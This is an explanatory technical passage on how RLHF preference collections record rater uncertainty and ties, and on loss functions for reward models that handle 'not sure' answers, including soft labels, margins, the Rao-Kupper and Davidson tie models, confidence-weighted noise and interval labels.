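Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to show on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The scale measured confidence rather than strength of preference, so a rater who was certain that one summary was very slightly better could honestly choose an end of the scale.

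The reward model's loss used only which response the rater preferred, so a barely confident choice counted as much as a certain one. The researchers used the confidence ratings elsewhere, to find the level above which they expected each rater's choices to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. A separate level for each rater allows for the possibility that one person's seven is another's eight. But the method judges reliability by agreement with the researchers, so a rater with firm and unusual tastes would seem overconfident.

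The team chose between finished reward models by testing them only on labels above these thresholds, which favoured models that did well on clear pairs. They found that low-confidence labels were less useful for training than high-confidence ones but still worth including, evidently because unsure raters picked the better answer often enough to help.

### Grades of "better"

Most later collections instead asked raters how strongly they preferred one answer to the other. Raters for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, chose between "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better" (*WebGPT*, 2021). A comparison took about ten minutes on average. The full procedure included marking how well each claim was supported, although most steps were optional in nine out of ten comparisons.

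For training, the team merged "much better" with "better" and counted ties as half a win for each answer. They also tried training on some of the more detailed ratings, but this didn't significantly improve the reward model's accuracy.

WebGPT's raters judged only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They didn't have to research the facts themselves, which removed one common reason for being unsure. At first they could also flag a question that made no sense and skip the rest of the comparison, but the team removed the flags because raters seemed to overuse them. Skipping saved raters effort but wouldn't have increased their pay, because they earned an hourly wage. A rater who understood the question and still couldn't decide had to guess or click "Equally good".

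Anthropic's raters chatted with a model, chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn, and marked on a scale how strongly they preferred it. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company kept only the comparisons with a preference above the weakest level, weighted them equally, and included no ties.

Filtering out the weakest preferences changes what the scores predict. Suppose 30% of clicks on some group of pairs are at the weakest level and split evenly, while the other 70% favour A 80% of the time. The filtered labels give a reward gap of 1.386, while all the clicks together, which favour A only 71% of the time, give a gap of 0.895. Anthropic found that the reward model trained on helpfulness data predicted people's choices with well-calibrated probabilities, but the test comparisons had passed through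 the same filter, so the result applies to choices where people had at least a moderate preference.

Some unclear cases remained after the filter. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of roughly 320 remaining comparisons. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) later reported a similar problem after training several reward models on Anthropic's published data in different random orders. For many pairs, the average gap between the two answers' scores was close to zero, and for some, the answer that the rater had rejected scored higher on average. These gaps are the models' estimates, however, and a model may give similar scores to two answers even when the difference was obvious to the rater.

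### "Negligibly better / unsure"

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that raters had to pick one of two answers, then rate it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last option combined a tiny preference with a lack of certainty.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Both predicted raters' choices much better at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

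| Rater's description of the chosen answer | Accuracy of helpfulness model | Accuracy of safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

An accuracy of 54.7% could arise in very different ways. The model might predict every choice on the lowest step only slightly better than chance. Or 10% of the clicks might come from raters who were sure of a small, visible improvement, such as a corrected spelling mistake, and the model might predict 97% of those. If the other 90% were random, its accuracy would be 0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.7%. The developer would then want to keep the reliable 10% but couldn't identify them, because the lowest step combines both kinds of click.

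Meta also used the preference levels in training, requiring larger score gaps for stronger preferences. An unsure rating on an important question therefore had the same effect as a confident rating on a trivial one.

As the Llama 2 models improved, raters chose the lowest of the four preference strengths more often. For Llama 3, Meta again collected four levels of strength, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports training only on pairs in which raters called one answer "significantly better" or "better" than the other. If better models produce pairs of answers that are closer in quality, this rule discards a growing share of the labels.

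The rule is defensible. Someone who calls an answer "significantly better" is probably both fairly sure and convinced that the difference matters, so the top grades are easier to interpret than the bottom ones. The Llama 2 team also argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the final model. Stiennon and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, but they had far fewer labels and were considering low confidence rather than weak preferences. Keeping weak labels may help a small dataset but make little difference to a very large one.

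Wider practice has changed little. Lambert notes in his textbook that developers reduced even an eight-point scale to a win or loss. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) attributes this reduction to convenience, because pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer are easy to train on. The eight-point scale itself has no neutral midpoint, so raters have to lean one way.

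### Collections since 2025

Newer collections give raters much the same options. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters could call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or say that neither was valid. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team removed a pair if even one of them said neither response was valid. For the remaining pairs, the team kept the three judgements that agreed most closely in strength. Both steps followed an earlier collection, HelpSteer2-Preference.

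Keeping only the three closest judgements can hide disagreement. Suppose two of five raters call A "better", one calls it "much better", one calls B "slightly better" and one calls B "better". The three closest judgements all favour A, so the published record shows a unanimous preference that two of the five raters didn't share. With five raters and no ties, at least three always favour the same answer, so such a filter can often turn disagreement into apparent consensus.

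*TaP* (2025) checked labels produced by language models against labels from three doctoral students. The students could choose "Response A Win", "Response B Win" or "Tie", so a student who was unsure had to guess or choose "Tie". The 2026 study of personalised ChatGPT answers likewise offered "about the same" but no separate option for raters who were unsure.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still offered a "can't tell" button to people comparing the behaviour of a simulated delivery vehicle, and excluded the comparisons on which they used it. The researchers had taught participants how many points each event was worth, so each comparison had a correct answer. Choosing "can't tell" in that experiment is therefore closer to failing to work out the answer than to having no settled preference.

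*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attaches information to each pair of answers rather than to the rater's choice, including how objective and how controversial the task is. Language models that label new pairs receive this information along with up to eight labelled examples. A developer may be able to use a controversy rating to anticipate disagreement, but not to tell whether a particular rater felt unsure, because a rater can hold a firm view on a controversial question.

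The table summarises the main collections. MultiPref is the dataset of about 10,000 pairs in which response times poorly predicted strength of preference.

| Collection | Answers available besides a plain choice | States that can share an answer | Treatment of the extra detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | "Tie" and "can't tell" | Unsureness and inability to judge | Ties counted as half a win each, "can't tell" left out |
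| Stiennon and colleagues | Nine points of confidence | Large and small differences of which the rater is equally sure | Only the direction used in training |
| *WebGPT* | Two grades of "better", "Equally good" and a flag for bad questions | Equality and unsureness | Grades merged, ties counted as half a win each |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Grades of strength | Small differences and unsureness | Weakest grade left out, the rest given equal weight |
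| *Llama 2* | Four grades, the lowest "negligibly better / unsure" | Tiny differences, equality, unsureness and inability to judge | Larger score gaps required for higher grades |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Four grades | Small differences and unsureness | Only the top two used |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Three grades and "Neither response is valid" | Small differences and unsureness | Pairs with any "neither" removed, three closest judgements kept |
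| MultiPref | Two grades and a tie | Equality and unsureness | Left to whoever uses the data |
| Public chatbot arenas | "Tie" and "both bad" | Equality and unsureness | Draws bring the two models' ratings closer |

### How different raters end up with the same label

A rater who clicks "slightly better" may be sure of a small difference or unsure about a large one. The four raters below illustrate how much the choice of scale matters. Three appeared in earlier examples, and the fourth must compare two computer programs without being able to read either. Their answers are guesses about how such people would use each scale.

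| Rater | Christiano and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | WebGPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that correcting a spelling mistake is a trivial improvement | The corrected answer | Very confident | "Better" | "Negligibly better / unsure" |
| Unsure which reply to a bereavement is right, but thinks it matters | "Can't tell" | Slightly confident | "Better" or "Equally good" | "Negligibly better / unsure" |
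| Sure that "Hello" and "Hi" are equally good | "Tie" | Midpoint | "Equally good" | "Negligibly better / unsure" |
| Unable to read either program | "Can't tell" | Midpoint | "Equally good" | "Negligibly better / unsure" |

All four comparisons get the lowest rating on the Llama 2 scale. Yet a developer would want to respond to each differently, perhaps by rewarding the corrected spelling a little, giving better guidance on bereavement, ignoring the choice of greeting and sending the programs to someone who can read code. Discarding every comparison with the lowest rating keeps three uninformative ones out of training, but it also loses the informative one about spelling.

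The confidence scale handles the first rater better, but, like the question about 100 picks, it doesn't measure how large the difference is. Either kind of scale has only one dimension, so to distinguish the first two raters, the developer has to ask both how much better the answer is and how sure the rater is that it is better.

Raters may confuse strength of preference with confidence even when a scale is meant to measure only one of them. Butler and colleagues suspected that some people in the lottery experiment with a slider used a scale of strength to express confidence. The Llama 2 results fit this suspicion: the model's accuracy fell steadily as reported strength decreased, as it would if raters often chose lower grades to express doubt. But answers closer in quality are also harder for a model to tell apart, so the same pattern could appear even if every rater reported strength correctly.

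### Disagreement between raters

Combining several raters' answers might recover some of the detail missing from each one. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several judgements per pair and published the individual judgements, previously available only in combined form. In MultiPref, four raters judged each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each of two answers from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a difference of 1 between the two scores as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one.

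A pair of answers counted as "diverging" if raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten possible causes. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair.

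| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

An unclear request in HelpSteer2 asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described such a server and the other began to imitate its screen, both sensible readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual tastes and interpretations rather than mistakes, so developers shouldn't treat dissenting labels as noise.

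The classification makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers and didn't ask the raters or have them judge the same pairs again. When two answers differ in length, one rater may firmly prefer the longer answer and another the shorter, or both may be unsure how much detail is best. Random variation can also produce a lot of disagreement among four raters. If each independently picked the better answer 88% of the time, they would split on 1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴, or about 40%, of pairs. This calculation ignores ties and the exclusion of mild disagreements, but it shows that the 39% alone can't rule out noise. Pairs where raters significantly preferred opposite answers are better evidence of different tastes, although careless reading could produce some of those too.

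#### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among raters. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset, using either one combined label per pair or every rater's separate label. They tested the models on 500 further pairs and report that both kinds scored contested pairs about as decisively as ones the raters agreed on.

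One model was trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2 scores directly. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice. It was 1.22 on diverging pairs, 1.34 on diverging pairs where raters on both sides had significant preferences, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called ties.

These figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. The gap for diverging pairs was about halfway between the gaps for agreed ties and agreed preferences, so the model's scores did differ somewhat between these kinds of pairs. The researchers always measured the gap in favour of the answer the model preferred, so random error in the scores would also make it positive. The gap was 0.86 even for ties, where most raters saw no winner. It is more worrying that the gap was larger for sharply contested pairs than for diverging pairs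 as a whole, because a confident score on sharply contested pairs is most likely to disappoint someone.

Part of the problem is that a majority vote gives the same label when three raters choose A and one chooses B as when all four choose A. Training on all the labels instead made the models less decisive in general. In MultiPref, their average probability for the favoured answer fell from 79% to 67% on agreed preferences and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. But, as with the 60% split earlier, a developer can't tell from even a perfectly fitted reward gap whether people are firmly divided or all mildly prefer A.

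Tests that use a language model as the judge have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently pick one answer as better even when people disagree about which is, and can penalise a model for asking what an unclear request means.

### What a tie means in a chatbot arena

Public arenas have some of the largest collections of ties. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes one of these websites, where visitors ask a question and vote on answers from two anonymous models. The votes determine the models' ratings. Under the Elo system from chess, a model's rating changes after each vote by

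K × (result − expected result)

where K sets the size of the changes and the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. A model rated 1,300 should take about 64% of the points against one rated 1,200. With K set to 20, a draw therefore costs the stronger model 20 × (0.64 − 0.5) = 2.8 points, which go to the weaker one. The calculation treats a draw as evidence that the two models are closer in ability than their ratings suggest.

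Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this interpretation on three sets of votes covering text, search and images. The largest had 106,000 votes on 55 models, and draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of each set. The researchers went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They ran each of four rating systems twice, first updating the ratings after every vote and then skipping the updates for draws.

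Ignoring draws improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though draws were still among the outcomes to predict. The average relative improvement for each system was between 0.5% and 3%. With Elo ratings on the search votes, for example, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come just from using fewer votes.

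The team then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. Even among the 10% of votes with the largest gaps, draws were only slightly less common than usual.

This is good evidence that a draw reveals little about whether two models are equally capable, but not that the two answers were unequal. If someone asks for the capital of France and both models say Paris, the answers are equally good, whatever the models' overall abilities. A leaderboard can reasonably ignore such a draw, but a reward model scores individual answers, so it can still learn from the draw that neither deserves a higher score.

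Tang and colleagues found fewer draws on the most subjective questions, which hints that "tie" votes didn't often come from people who couldn't weigh one quality against another. Creative work may provoke stronger reactions, and visitors usually ask their own questions and may know what they want better than a hired rater would. But the researchers didn't ask anyone why they had clicked "tie", and a language model's rating of a question is only a rough guide to how hard the voter found the choice.

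Their analysis also puts all draws in one category, although arenas may offer "tie" and "both bad" as separate buttons. Easy questions should produce more pairs of good answers and hard questions more pairs of bad ones, so combining the two kinds of draw could partly hide how difficulty affects each. The distinction would also matter for training, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference between two scores. It would treat two excellent answers and two useless ones alike unless the developer also used the "both bad" label in training.

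## Training a reward model on unsure answers

A developer who lets raters answer "not sure" has to decide how the loss should handle that answer. Some developers drop the pair, while others give it a label of one half, model ties explicitly, treat the click as less reliable, or accept a range of predictions. Each method assumes something different about what the rater meant, and the choice can change the fitted scores a lot.

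To compare the methods on the same data, suppose raters judge 100 similar pairs, each with a warm answer A and a plain answer B. They choose A 48 times, B 12 times and "not sure" 40 times. As before, d is the reward gap r_A − r_B.

### Dropped pairs, soft labels and margins

If the developer drops the 40 unsure pairs, the rest favour A by 4 to 1 and the fitted gap is ln 4 = 1.386. This treats "not sure" as no evidence about the answers, which makes sense when a rater can't read either of two computer programs, but it discards the judgement of a rater who finds "Hello" and "Hi" equally good.

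A soft label keeps the pair in the training data and lets y be any number between 0 and 1. The loss is still the cross-entropy, −[y ln σ(d) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(d))]. Its gradient with respect to d is σ(d) − y, so a label of 0.5 pulls the gap towards zero. In the example, the average label is 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, and the fitted gap is ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.754, just over half the gap from dropping the unsure answers.

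*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the average soft label on a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. Under this assumption, the 40 unsure raters would split 20 to 20 if forced to choose. If 28 of them would pick A instead, the forced-choice share for A would be 76%, and labeling their unsure answers 0.5 would understate it.

When the assumption holds, soft labels and forced clicks would produce the same scores given unlimited data. With limited data, a model trained on soft labels should overfit less, because a steady 0.5 replaces a random 0 or 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit noise.

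The same loss accepts graded answers, so "slightly better" might become 0.75. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that this means 75% of the population would prefer A. That gives the number a definite meaning, but it changes the question from what the rater prefers to what other people prefer. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly everyone would choose the one without it, so a rater who follows the instruction must call that answer "better" rather than "slightly better", however trivial the difference. A rater with firm but unusual tastes must report the majority's preference instead of their own.

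A margin uses grades differently. Llama 2's requirement of larger gaps for stronger preferences takes the form

loss = −ln σ(d − m)

where d is the gap in favour of the chosen answer and m is larger for higher grades. If the current gap is 1, the gradient has a size of 0.27 when m is 0 and 0.5 when m is 1, so training pushes harder on strong preferences. An unsure click with a margin of 0 still counts as an ordinary win.

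### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Statisticians added ties to the Bradley-Terry model long before anyone trained a language model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two best-known versions.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper started in 1967 from the idea that a judge can't perceive small differences. The judge perceives d plus a random error e, calls A better if d + e is above a threshold α, calls B better if it is below −α, and declares a tie in between. This is the threshold model that Hey and colleagues used for lotteries, but with errors that follow the sigmoid. It gives

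P(A) = σ(d − α)

P(B) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) = (ν² − 1) P(A) P(B)

where ν = exp(α). When ν is 1 the threshold is zero, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model returns. The loss for a win is −ln σ(d − α), which is the same as a fixed margin of α.

Roger Davidson started in 1970 from two requirements. The odds of A against B, leaving ties aside, should still be exp(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The chance of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, √(P(A)P(B)). Write p for P(B). The first requirement makes P(A) equal to p exp(d), and the second makes P(tie) equal to 2νp exp(d/2), where ν is now Davidson's own parameter. The three must add up to 1, so

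P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(d) + 2ν exp(d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν exp(d/2) / (1 + exp(d) + 2ν exp(d/2))

Chen and colleagues assume that equally good answers tie half the time, so they set ν to 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and to 1 in Davidson's.

| Reward gap d | Rao-Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

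The two models predict the same rate of ties when two answers are equally good, but Davidson's predicts far more ties than the other when one answer is much better. They also give different estimates from the same 100 judgements. The last column below again gives the odds after training with β = 0.1.

| Treatment of the 40 unsure answers | Fitted gap | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label of 0.5 | 0.754 | 1,900 to 1 |
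| Rao-Kupper, with ν fitted to these data | 0.956 | 14,000 to 1 |
| Davidson, with ν fitted to these data | 1.386 | 1 million to 1 |
| Dropped | 1.386 | 1 million to 1 |

Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping the ties because its first requirement sets d from the ratio of wins alone. The number of ties determines only ν. But in a real dataset, many kinds of pairs share one ν, so an unusually high number of ties on one kind lowers the gap for that kind.

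### Why tie models misread a torn rater

In both models, a tie is most likely when the rewards are equal and becomes less likely as they move apart, so training on a tie pushes unequal rewards together. Davidson's formula simplifies to P(tie) = ν / (ν + cosh(d/2)), and the hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is smallest at zero and grows in both directions. In the Rao-Kupper model, the slope of ln P(tie) is σ(α − d) − σ(α + d), which is positive when d is below zero and negative when d is above it.

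That is correct for "Hello" and "Hi". It is a poor reading of the rater who is torn between the kind and the blunt reply to the short-story writer, as the small-improvement test brings out. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of three judgements:

- not sure between the kind reply and the blunt one
- not sure between the improved kind reply and the blunt one
- the improved kind reply is better than the original

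A Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3 fits these answers best when it scores the blunt reply 0.90 above the original kind reply and 0.90 below the improved one. With β = 0.1, the improved reply would be about 8,100 times as likely as the blunt one, even though the rater declined to rank them. A soft label of 0.5 gives a similar result, with gaps of 0.76.

Part of the problem comes from giving each answer a single score, since any reward model that does this must rank the three replies or give two of them the same score. The tie model adds to the problem by treating every "not sure" as a sign that the answers are close, which also shrinks the one gap the rater was certain about. The more often raters are torn between answers that differ in important ways, the more strongly the model learns that those differences don't matter.

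### Giving "not sure" its own probability

The developer can instead let a second output of the model predict how likely raters are to be unsure about a pair. Call that probability q:

P(not sure) = q

P(A) = (1 − q) σ(d)

P(B) = (1 − q) (1 − σ(d))

The model can now predict a high q for the kind and blunt replies and a low q for two answers that differ only by a spelling mistake, whatever the reward gaps. The loss for an unsure answer is −ln q, which doesn't contain d, so unsure pairs don't affect the scores except through any features that the two outputs share. But the developer learns which requests leave people unsure, and could use that to make the finished system explain a trade-off or ask the user a question.

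A developer who gives raters separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell" can use both approaches. The "equally good" answers can go into a tie model, where they pull the scores together, and the "can't tell" answers can train q.

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, go part of the way. They had language models compare cover letters and name the features on which each pair differed. If a judge didn't mention a feature, that counted as no verdict, with probability

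P(no verdict) = 1 / (1 + 2 exp(γ) cosh Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the letters on that feature and γ measures how readily the judge mentions it. With γ at 0, the probability is 33% for equal letters and 12% when Δ is 2. With γ at −2, it is 79% and 50%. So γ raises or lowers the whole curve, but the peak stays at equality, and γ varies only between features, not between pairs. A judge's silence about a feature is also some distance from a person's report of being torn.

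### Confidence as a measure of noise

If raters choose an answer and then state their confidence, the developer can train on both. The simplest way is to multiply each choice's loss by a weight based on confidence, such as 0.5 for an unsure choice. This reduces the influence of unsure choices on features shared with other pairs, but does not change the reward gap they imply. If every choice on some kind of pair has half weight and 60% favour answer A, the fitted gap is still 0.405.

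Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, treat low confidence as a sign of noise instead. They built a system that learns which vibrations a person likes from a game controller. Thirteen people each compared 40 pairs of vibrations and rated their confidence from 1 ("very unsure") to 5 ("very sure"). The system assumed

P(A chosen) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / √(2λ² + s²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s is the noise for the stated level of confidence, and λ is a small constant for any other variation. The researchers set the five values of s with pilot studies and simulations. The last two columns below follow from the formula if λ is negligible.

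| Stated confidence | Noise s | Chance of choosing A when it is better by 1 | Utility gap implied by a 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 54% | 2.28 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.003 |

This approach can represent cases that a fixed noise level can't. The rater who is certain about the spelling mistake can be modeled with a tiny gap and almost no noise. If a rater is unsure which of two replies about a bereavement is right, but thinks the right one is far better, the model can use a large gap with a lot of noise. An unsure click still records which reply the rater leaned toward.

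In the last column, a 60/40 split among very unsure raters implies a gap more than ten times as large as the same split among fairly sure ones. The danger is that if the unsure raters reached 60% by habitually picking the longer answer, the method would magnify that habit, given enough clicks. The method also assumes that noise varies by a factor of 900 between the lowest and highest confidence, which is a strong assumption given the weak link in the Nottingham experiment. Vibrations may differ from lotteries, but a developer would want repeated judgements from the same raters before copying these values.

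Zhang, Dao and colleagues report that the system predicted people's preferences accurately within the 40 comparisons. The result covers the whole system, including how it chooses pairs, so it doesn't by itself show how much the confidence ratings helped. Their simulation doesn't show this either, because they designed the simulated user's confidence to rise with the difference in utility, which made confidence the same thing as strength of preference.

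### Interval labels

An interval label gives the model a range of acceptable predictions. Julian Lienen and Eyke Hüllermeier proposed the idea for image classification in *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation* (2021). Classifiers trained on labels of exactly 1 tend to become overconfident, and a common remedy is to lower the label to, say, 0.9. But then training pulls a prediction of 0.95 down toward 0.9, although nothing is wrong with it. Lienen and Hüllermeier instead use the label "at least 0.9", so training doesn't lower a prediction of 0.95.

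To extend this to a range with two ends, let the label be [l, u] and let P = σ(d) be the model's probability for A.

1. If P lies between l and u, the loss is zero.
2. If P is above u, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from u to P, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are: u ln(u/P) + (1 − u) ln[(1 − u)/(1 − P)].
3. If P is below l, the loss is the same expression with l in place of u.

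A rater might say they would pick A between 40 and 80 times in 100. When P is outside this range, the gradient with respect to d is the distance from P to the nearer end. A soft label would probably reduce the range to its midpoint, 0.6.

| Model's prediction for A | Gradient with soft label 0.6 | Gradient with interval [0.4, 0.8] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
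| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The soft label pulls a prediction of 0.7 down to 0.6, as if the rater had reported exactly 0.6. The interval leaves the prediction at 0.7, where other data have put it. When the prediction is 0.9, both labels pull it down, but the interval pulls a third as hard.

Several of the earlier methods are special cases. The interval [1, 1] is an ordinary win, [0.5, 0.5] is a soft label for someone sure that the answers are equal, and [0, 1] is equivalent to dropping the pair. The torn rater and the indifferent one therefore no longer share a label. If the rater gives [0.2, 0.8] for each version of the kind reply against the blunt one, and [0.9, 1] for the improved version against the original, then scores of −1.1, 0 and 1.1 for the original, blunt and improved replies give zero loss on all three labels. Many other sets of scores also give zero loss, so the intervals don't determine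 which set the model learns.

Because of that freedom, wide intervals teach the model very little, and a rater who always answers "0 to 100" contributes nothing. The method also treats the ends of an interval as strict limits, but people often don't mean them that strictly. Survey respondents, for example, often think their income could fall below the figure they gave as the "lowest possible." A developer could allow for this by widening every interval by a few points.

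No well-known project has published a language-model reward model trained on intervals from human raters, though lesser-known work may exist. The case for interval labels therefore rests on how the loss behaves and on experiments with other kinds of unsure answers.

### Where the ties in experiments came from

In 2024 several teams tested losses for ties and grades on language models. Besides the two already mentioned, Liu, Ge and Zhu (*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*) and Guo, Yin and colleagues (*TODO*) both used the Rao-Kupper model. They trained models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Only one of the datasets contained ties labeled by people.

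| Work | Data | Source of the ties or grades |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Pan and colleagues | An existing set of preference pairs | Simulated from the scores of a larger reward model |
| Liu, Ge and Zhu | Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | Llama 3 and Qwen 2, asked whether two answers were equally good |
| Chen and colleagues | Translations | Nearly equal scores from an automatic metric |
| Chen and colleagues | Reddit summaries | The smallest reward gaps according to a trained model |
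| Guo and colleagues | UltraFeedback, a set of rated model answers | Equal scores from GPT-4 |
| Guo and colleagues | Votes from Chatbot Arena | Human visitors |

In the first five rows, a tie is a pair of answers that had similar scores or that a language model judged equal. Defining ties this way nearly guarantees that they fit the tie models' central assumption. The experiments can show whether a loss handles near-equal answers well, but they include no raters who were unsure which of two very different answers was better.

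#### Finer grades

Liu, Pan and colleagues converted the larger reward model's scores into probabilities and simulated raters with two, three or five possible answers. If the probability for A was, say, 0.8, a simulated rater with three options answered "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, which averages 0.8 when "better" counts as 1 and "same" as 0.5. They trained two small reward models on the labels, repeated each run five times, and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs from other sources.

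| Labels used in training | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the middle option. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the differences were below one percentage point. The results also come from simulated raters, which the researchers programmed to satisfy their assumption exactly.

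Human grades have worked less well, and neither WebGPT's developers nor Kaufmann and colleagues got a clear improvement from them. Raters may use "slightly better" too inconsistently for it to work like a probability.

In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues held the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. RewardBench accuracy showed no clear trend. For Gemma it was 83.2% without ties, 84.9% with a quarter of ties and 82.8% with half. With only ties, both models did no better than guessing, since giving every answer the same score satisfies the labels. Ties had a much larger effect on how closely the predicted probabilities matched the original ones. Gemma's average cross-entropy fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 with a quarter of ties. Giving every pair even odds would score 0.69. Without ties, Gemma did far worse than that because, although it usually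 ranked the answers correctly, it greatly overestimated the gaps between them.

Liu, Pan and colleagues also argue against tie models, which add a parameter that developers must tune and would need more parameters for five grades. They say a reward model has to guide training and doesn't need to predict ties. This objection is fair if "not sure" means "equal", since a soft label then does nearly the same job more simply. It is weaker if a developer wants to know where people are torn.

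#### What forcing ties does to the gaps

Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out what happens if raters really follow the Rao-Kupper model but have no tie button. They assume that raters toss a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula then learns the gap

d + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²) exp(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−d))]

where d is the true gap. With ν = 3, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77, a gap of 2 becomes 1.61 and a gap of 4 becomes 3.51. Very small gaps shrink by a quarter, while large ones lose at most 0.51. Adjusting β can't fully undo this, because the shrinkage isn't proportional. But if unsure raters lean the right way instead of tossing a coin, the true distortion is smaller.

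A developer can also apply the formula in reverse to correct existing forced choices without collecting any ties. When Liu, Ge and Zhu did this with Anthropic's data and a 160-million-parameter model, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 53.3%, barely above chance, to 60.4% at the best of three settings. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version's answers won 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen 2, excluding ties.

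They then used the two language models to identify ties in the same data, which contain more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen 2 labeled 3,553, so the number depended heavily on which model was used. Because there were so few ties, the researchers built smaller training sets with a rising share of them. The tie model's advantage over ordinary training grew with that share and was greatest when every pair was a tie. In that all-tie set, however, the ordinary method was trained only on pairs that had been labeled equal and then assigned a forced winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu acknowledge that their main limitation is the lack of ties labeled by humans.

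#### Ties in direct preference optimisation

Chen and colleagues asked whether ties are worth keeping. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model being trained with the starting model. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant for the prompt. The difference between two answers' rewards can replace d in either tie model.

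A model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave roughly 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 of each for French to English. In the summarisation task, ties made up about 15% of the data.

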